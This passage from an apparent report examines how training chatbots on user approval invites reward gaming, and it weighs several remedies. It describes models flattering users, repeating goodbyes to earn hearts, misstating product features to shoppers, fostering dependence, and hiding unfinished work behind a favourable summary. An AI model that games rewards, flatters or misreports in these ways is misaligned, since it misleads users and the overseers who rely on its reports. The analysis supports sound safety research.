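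Judges also did worse on errors they couldn't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72% when it had needed the complaint. An operator that has a model grade itself, or grade a model of similar ability, is therefore likely to miss many of the mistakes the model can't correct.

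Model graders can help with routine checks, but they can't replace users. They are most useful when someone specifies what to look for. For instance, the grader whose judgments about planted errors mostly matched a human's was given the complaint.

Operators have good reason to read complaints even if they don't trust the thumbs-down rate. If one user reports that the chatbot confirmed a booking that was never made, the operator can search its logs for every session in which the booking tool returned an error and the chatbot confirmed the booking anyway. That search may uncover hundreds of failures that nobody reported.

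## Changing the training signal

Thumbs-down feedback can help an operator find errors, such as a false booking confirmation, even if the operator never trains a model on it. Developers who want to train on user feedback can limit its influence, collect it later or correct its known biases. Each of these changes makes some kinds of gaming less rewarding, but a model can learn to exploit the new signal too.

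### Clicks only for finding faults

The most cautious rule is to use thumbs-downs to choose which conversations reviewers read, and never to score responses in training. The reviewer decides whether the complaint is justified. If it is, the developer can write a test for the fault or add a corrected answer to the training data.

This rule works against sycophancy and other habits that a model learns because users like them. If a user presses thumbs-down on a justified refusal, for example, a reviewer can dismiss the complaint. Reviewers would probably dismiss quite a few complaints, since crowdworkers disagreed with 21% of the dislikes from BlenderBot 3's users.

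The rule can't help with failures that users never notice, and clicks can still influence which version of a model a team releases. This influence is much weaker than in training, because a choice among 16 versions carries no more information than the answers to four yes-or-no questions (2⁴ = 16), while a reward model can learn from a million rated responses.

A more likely problem is that a team with a target for the thumbs-down rate will fix whatever annoys the most people. It might fix a curt tone that draws 200 clicks a week before false confirmations that draw three. Corrections also need their own tests. When Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna on answers rewritten in response to WildChat users' complaints, its score rose on one benchmark and fell on another.

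### A low weight or an early stop

A developer who keeps user approval in the reward can give it a small weight. Meta tried two weights for heart reactions, and even the lower one nearly tripled the share of messages containing "bye".

Suppose the reward is *Q* + *wU*, where *Q* is a separate quality score, *U* is predicted approval and *w* is the weight on approval. The covariance formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that light training makes a habit more common if responses with the habit earn a higher average reward than responses without it. If agreeing with mistaken users lowers *Q* by 0.5 on average and raises *U* by 2, it changes the average reward by 2*w* − 0.5, so light training makes agreement more common only if *w* is above 0.25.

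A low weight therefore helps against flattery that the quality score penalises. But if an invented fact and a true one receive the same quality score, *Q*, any positive weight favours whichever users prefer. A low weight then only slows the spread of such mistakes.

Frequent retraining can undo even that. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a bad habit by 1.2. A habit that appears in 1% of responses appears in 1.2% after one update, which nobody would notice. After 25 updates, its odds have risen 95-fold and it appears in 49% of responses. Cursor can retrain Composer every five hours, and at that rate 25 updates would take a little over five days. The factor of 1.2 is invented, not an estimate for Composer. A developer can limit the build-up by penalising drift from a fixed original model instead of from the latest version.

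Stopping training early can prevent over-optimisation, but it's hard to know when to stop, since predicted approval can keep rising after quality has peaked. The reinforcement-learning curve from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* × log *d*), has its peak where

log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1

The peak comes at a KL of about 7.4 if *a*/*b* is 2, and about 2.7 if *a*/*b* is 1.5. A developer who slightly overestimates this ratio could train far too long, so it's safer to measure quality during training than to calculate a stopping point in advance. The measure of quality has to be something other than predicted approval.

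### Requiring a minimum of quality

In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for poor quality. Han and colleagues suggest preventing this by counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect the helpfulness model to accept a goodbye when the user is leaving but not a goodbye in every message. They did not test this idea, leaving it for future work.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for feedback on a business plan with a serious flaw, and the developer scores three possible answers from 0 to 10. Under the threshold rule, approval counts only if quality is at least 7.

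| Answer | Quality | Approval | Sum | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw bluntly | 8 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Points out the flaw kindly | 8 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Praises the plan and ignores the flaw | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 |

Adding the scores gives empty praise the highest reward. With the threshold, the kind and honest answer scores highest, and approval still usefully favours it over the blunt one. Halving the weight on approval would also have fixed this example, but other scores might need a different weight. The threshold always ranks answers with a quality of at least 7 above those with a lower quality.

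The threshold also helps with tasks that are too hard for the model. If no answer reaches a quality score of 7, approval never counts, so the model gains nothing from making its mistakes more pleasant or harder for users to spot. This only works if the quality score reflects the mistakes, because approval still counts for an answer that scores 8 despite a hidden mistake.

Above the threshold, approval can still outweigh quality. An answer with quality 9 and approval 5 earns 14, while one with quality 7 and approval 8 earns 15, so training can push quality down to the minimum. The jump at the threshold also strongly rewards exploiting errors in the quality score. When approval is 8, raising the quality score from 6.9 to 7 raises the reward from 6.9 to 15. Williams and colleagues saw a similar problem with filters, when chatbots learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that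 passed. Using approval only to choose between answers of nearly equal quality would reduce both problems.

Meta's chatbot repeated goodbyes most often when users' messages were unclear, such as gibberish. The quality score was most needed for these messages, but it might also have been least reliable there. Han and colleagues found it important to use each reward model on prompts similar to its training prompts, and the helpfulness model was trained mainly on ordinary conversations, instructions and reasoning problems.

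### Ratings after the consequences

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot right after the conversation can only rate what they expect from the purchase, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Exaggeration is more likely to hurt the chatbot's score if the customer rates it after the product arrives.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main setting, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The chatbot can see a list of each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them before deciding which product to buy, if any.

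The researchers trained some chatbots on feedback given at the end of the conversation and others on feedback given after the customer had learned whether the product had the feature. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome. It compared two shops and chose the one with the more satisfactory service, instead of giving a thumbs up or down. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

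To measure whether customers were better off, the researchers calculated a "true utility":

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

Someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable product costs $800 therefore scores 0.8.

When Llama-2-7B was trained by reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, customers' average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average true utility was −0.71. Since no customer can score below −1, at least 71% must have bought something unsuitable. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. The researchers found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

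The researchers then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B on 200 people. They gave each participant a feature the product had to have and let them ask about it and the price. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
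|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an operator who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. The second ratings differed by more than a point. A thumbs-down button under the last message would probably not have revealed the problem either.

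However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each, and participants read pre-written replies. The result therefore depends heavily on how each chatbot happened to answer in those scenarios, and the paper's very small p-values probably overstate the certainty. Participants were also shopping for a requirement the researchers had given them, so they had less at stake than real customers.

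Real people compared the finished chatbots but didn't provide the training feedback. In a separate test, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%.

Training only on shopping also affected other behaviour. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama-3-8B's average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback. Scores changed less on a measure of how much its answers shifted with users' stated preferences, where lower is better. They went from 0.685 before training to 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback.

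### The limits of simulated consequences

A simulation can help even if it's inaccurate. Its input doesn't include the chatbot's conversation with the customer, so the chatbot can't use that conversation to make the predicted outcome better. When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the small chatbot's own model, utility was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large model.

But a chatbot can exploit an error it didn't cause. If the simulation assumes that every refurbished laptop works, the chatbot can earn a high reward by recommending refurbished laptops.

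A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that if evaluators see *N* steps of the consequences, the later steps can change the comparison between two policies by at most

*γ*^(*N* + 1) × *r* / (1 − *γ*)

where *r* is the largest possible difference in value within one step and *γ* is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If *γ* is 0.9 and *r* is 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Looking further ahead therefore helps, but harm that appears late can easily escape a short simulation. The formula also covers only the steps that evaluators don't see, not their misjudgements of the ones they do.

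One of the paper's examples shows how a chatbot can game partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks were adjustable. That wouldn't have shown the customer that the cheaper model had them too, so the customer had no reason to complain about paying $180 too much. The researchers also tried "oracle" hindsight, which reveals all the relevant information, but real customers rarely get that.

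Shopping is also an easy case because a developer with a list of product features could check the chatbot's claims against it and might not need a simulation. Simulating consequences would be more valuable for advice about a career or a relationship, but those consequences are much harder to predict. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations need a more adaptive method and that the same outcome can suit one person and not another.

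Collecting feedback after the real consequences avoids the simulation's errors, but users can still make their own. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which users had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement. The consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble, yet most of these users still believed what Claude had told them.

Cursor expects delayed feedback to become more common in its training. Users now typically react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours before anyone looks at the result. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome. That's plausible if users inspect the work, but if they read only the agent's summary, the agent can still get a good rating by hiding what it left undone.

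### Whether users come back

Developers can also reward a model for what users do over weeks, such as whether they return. This discourages tricks that please users at first but disappoint them later. OpenAI promised to move toward this approach after the GPT-4o rollback, and Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention and trust as signals.

Retention is hard to train on because it depends on much more than any single response. Suppose one kind of answer raises the return rate from 50% to 50.1%. Detecting that increase at the usual significance level and power would take about 3.9 million users in each group. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict than hearts.

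A bigger problem is that people may come back because they have become dependent. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude. In the severe cases, users asked it what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. Training on retention would strongly reward a chatbot for keeping these users and penalise it for losing someone who found a job with its help and no longer needed it.

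According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian*, a second-hand summary of reporting by The Information, OpenAI has begun to prioritise engagement metrics when fine-tuning its models. The article cites ChatGPT's tendency to end answers with several suggestions for what to ask next. Such suggestions can be useful, so they don't prove on their own that engagement was the goal.

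*Who's in Charge?* recommends using rewards that account for long-term outcomes and having the assistant periodically ask users how things are going. A developer could, for instance, ask people whether they are happy with how much they use the product. This would catch some unwanted dependence, but a chatbot that had become someone's closest confidant might influence that answer too.

### Removing known biases

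A developer who knows that a reward model favours agreement can try to remove that preference and keep the rest. This is difficult because agreement often accompanies things users rightly value. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for people's well-being, warns that models can learn to confuse sympathy with endorsement. It cites reports of conversations in which frightened users described delusions and the assistant kept affirming the delusions instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. A developer can't tell from a single approval score whether the user liked the sympathy or the endorsement.

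*One Bias After Another* (2026) tries to separate agreement with the user from the rest of the reward model's signal. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers look for the direction in which these lists differ between answers that agree with the user's suggestion and answers that don't, then cancel that part of the signal.

They tested this correction on five reward models and four question sets. They measured how often a model that had preferred the correct answer switched to a wrong one because the user had suggested it. The rate fell in 17 of the 20 combinations, and 12 of the reductions were statistically significant. One model's rate dropped from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set. But another's rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, also a significant change, so a developer can't assume the correction will work on a given model without testing it. The method also removes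 only biases that someone has identified, and further training may exploit others.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable, because the model may also stop updating when users give it good reason to. Suppose users correct a model 200 times and are right half the time. A model that always gives in and one that never does would each be right 100 times. A test that included only the users' mistakes would give the model that never gives in a perfect score, so developers need to test both right and wrong corrections. The paper's experiments used openly available models, and it describes its attempts to alter their internal signals as preliminary.

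### The dispute over thumbs data as a reward

After the GPT-4o rollback, some commentators criticised OpenAI for not promising to use thumbs clicks only for assessment and no longer as a reward. They worried that more capable models would find more ways to exploit such a simple signal, and that launch tests would catch only the problems someone had thought to test for.

OpenAI called thumbs data "often useful" and treated the failure mainly as a problem of balance and testing. It argued that every reward signal "has its quirks" and that a better and more comprehensive set of signals produces better models. Besides adding sycophancy tests, it promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and said it might let volunteers try some new models before launch. These measures could stop a flattering model from reaching the public, but they don't make flattery less rewarding during training.

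Han and colleagues give the best argument for using people's reactions. Paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not want what users want, so a developer who ignores users still trains on someone's preferences. Paid raters can also favour agreement. But Han and colleagues don't propose relying on heart reactions alone.

Jackson and colleagues say each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report", which Cursor can use to repair its training. This approach let Cursor keep learning from users after both of Composer's failures. But it depends on someone noticing the cheating, and the critics mostly worry about cases where nobody does.

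*Who's in Charge?* found that, among rated conversations with Claude, the share with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, which may strengthen the critics' case. The rise may have occurred because the model made fewer basic mistakes, so complaints about them became a smaller part of the feedback. If so, ratings become less useful for training as models improve, because they depend less on competence and more on what people like to hear. The researchers couldn't rule out other explanations, such as a change in who gives ratings.

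OpenAI apparently still wants to learn from users. In early December 2025, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google, as Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025). According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, he wanted "better use of user signals", which Futurism takes to mean more engagement even if that means more sycophancy. The phrase is too vague to establish that, since a complaint is also a user signal.

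According to published notes on the *Wall Street Journal* version of the article, people involved said that much of GPT-4o's popularity came from OpenAI training it on users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. The training used side-by-side comparisons rather than thumbs clicks, but the results suggest that a model can become much more popular without becoming much more capable.

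How safe it is to use user feedback as a reward depends largely on whether the developer can check for problems that users miss. A coding company can run tests and see whether an edit stays in the code, so it has a chance of catching a model that pleases users with broken code. Nobody has an equally good test for comforting someone after a breakup or advising them on a family quarrel. The case for keeping feedback clicks out of the reward is strongest in these conversations, which are also where Meta's training on heart reactions raised approval the most.
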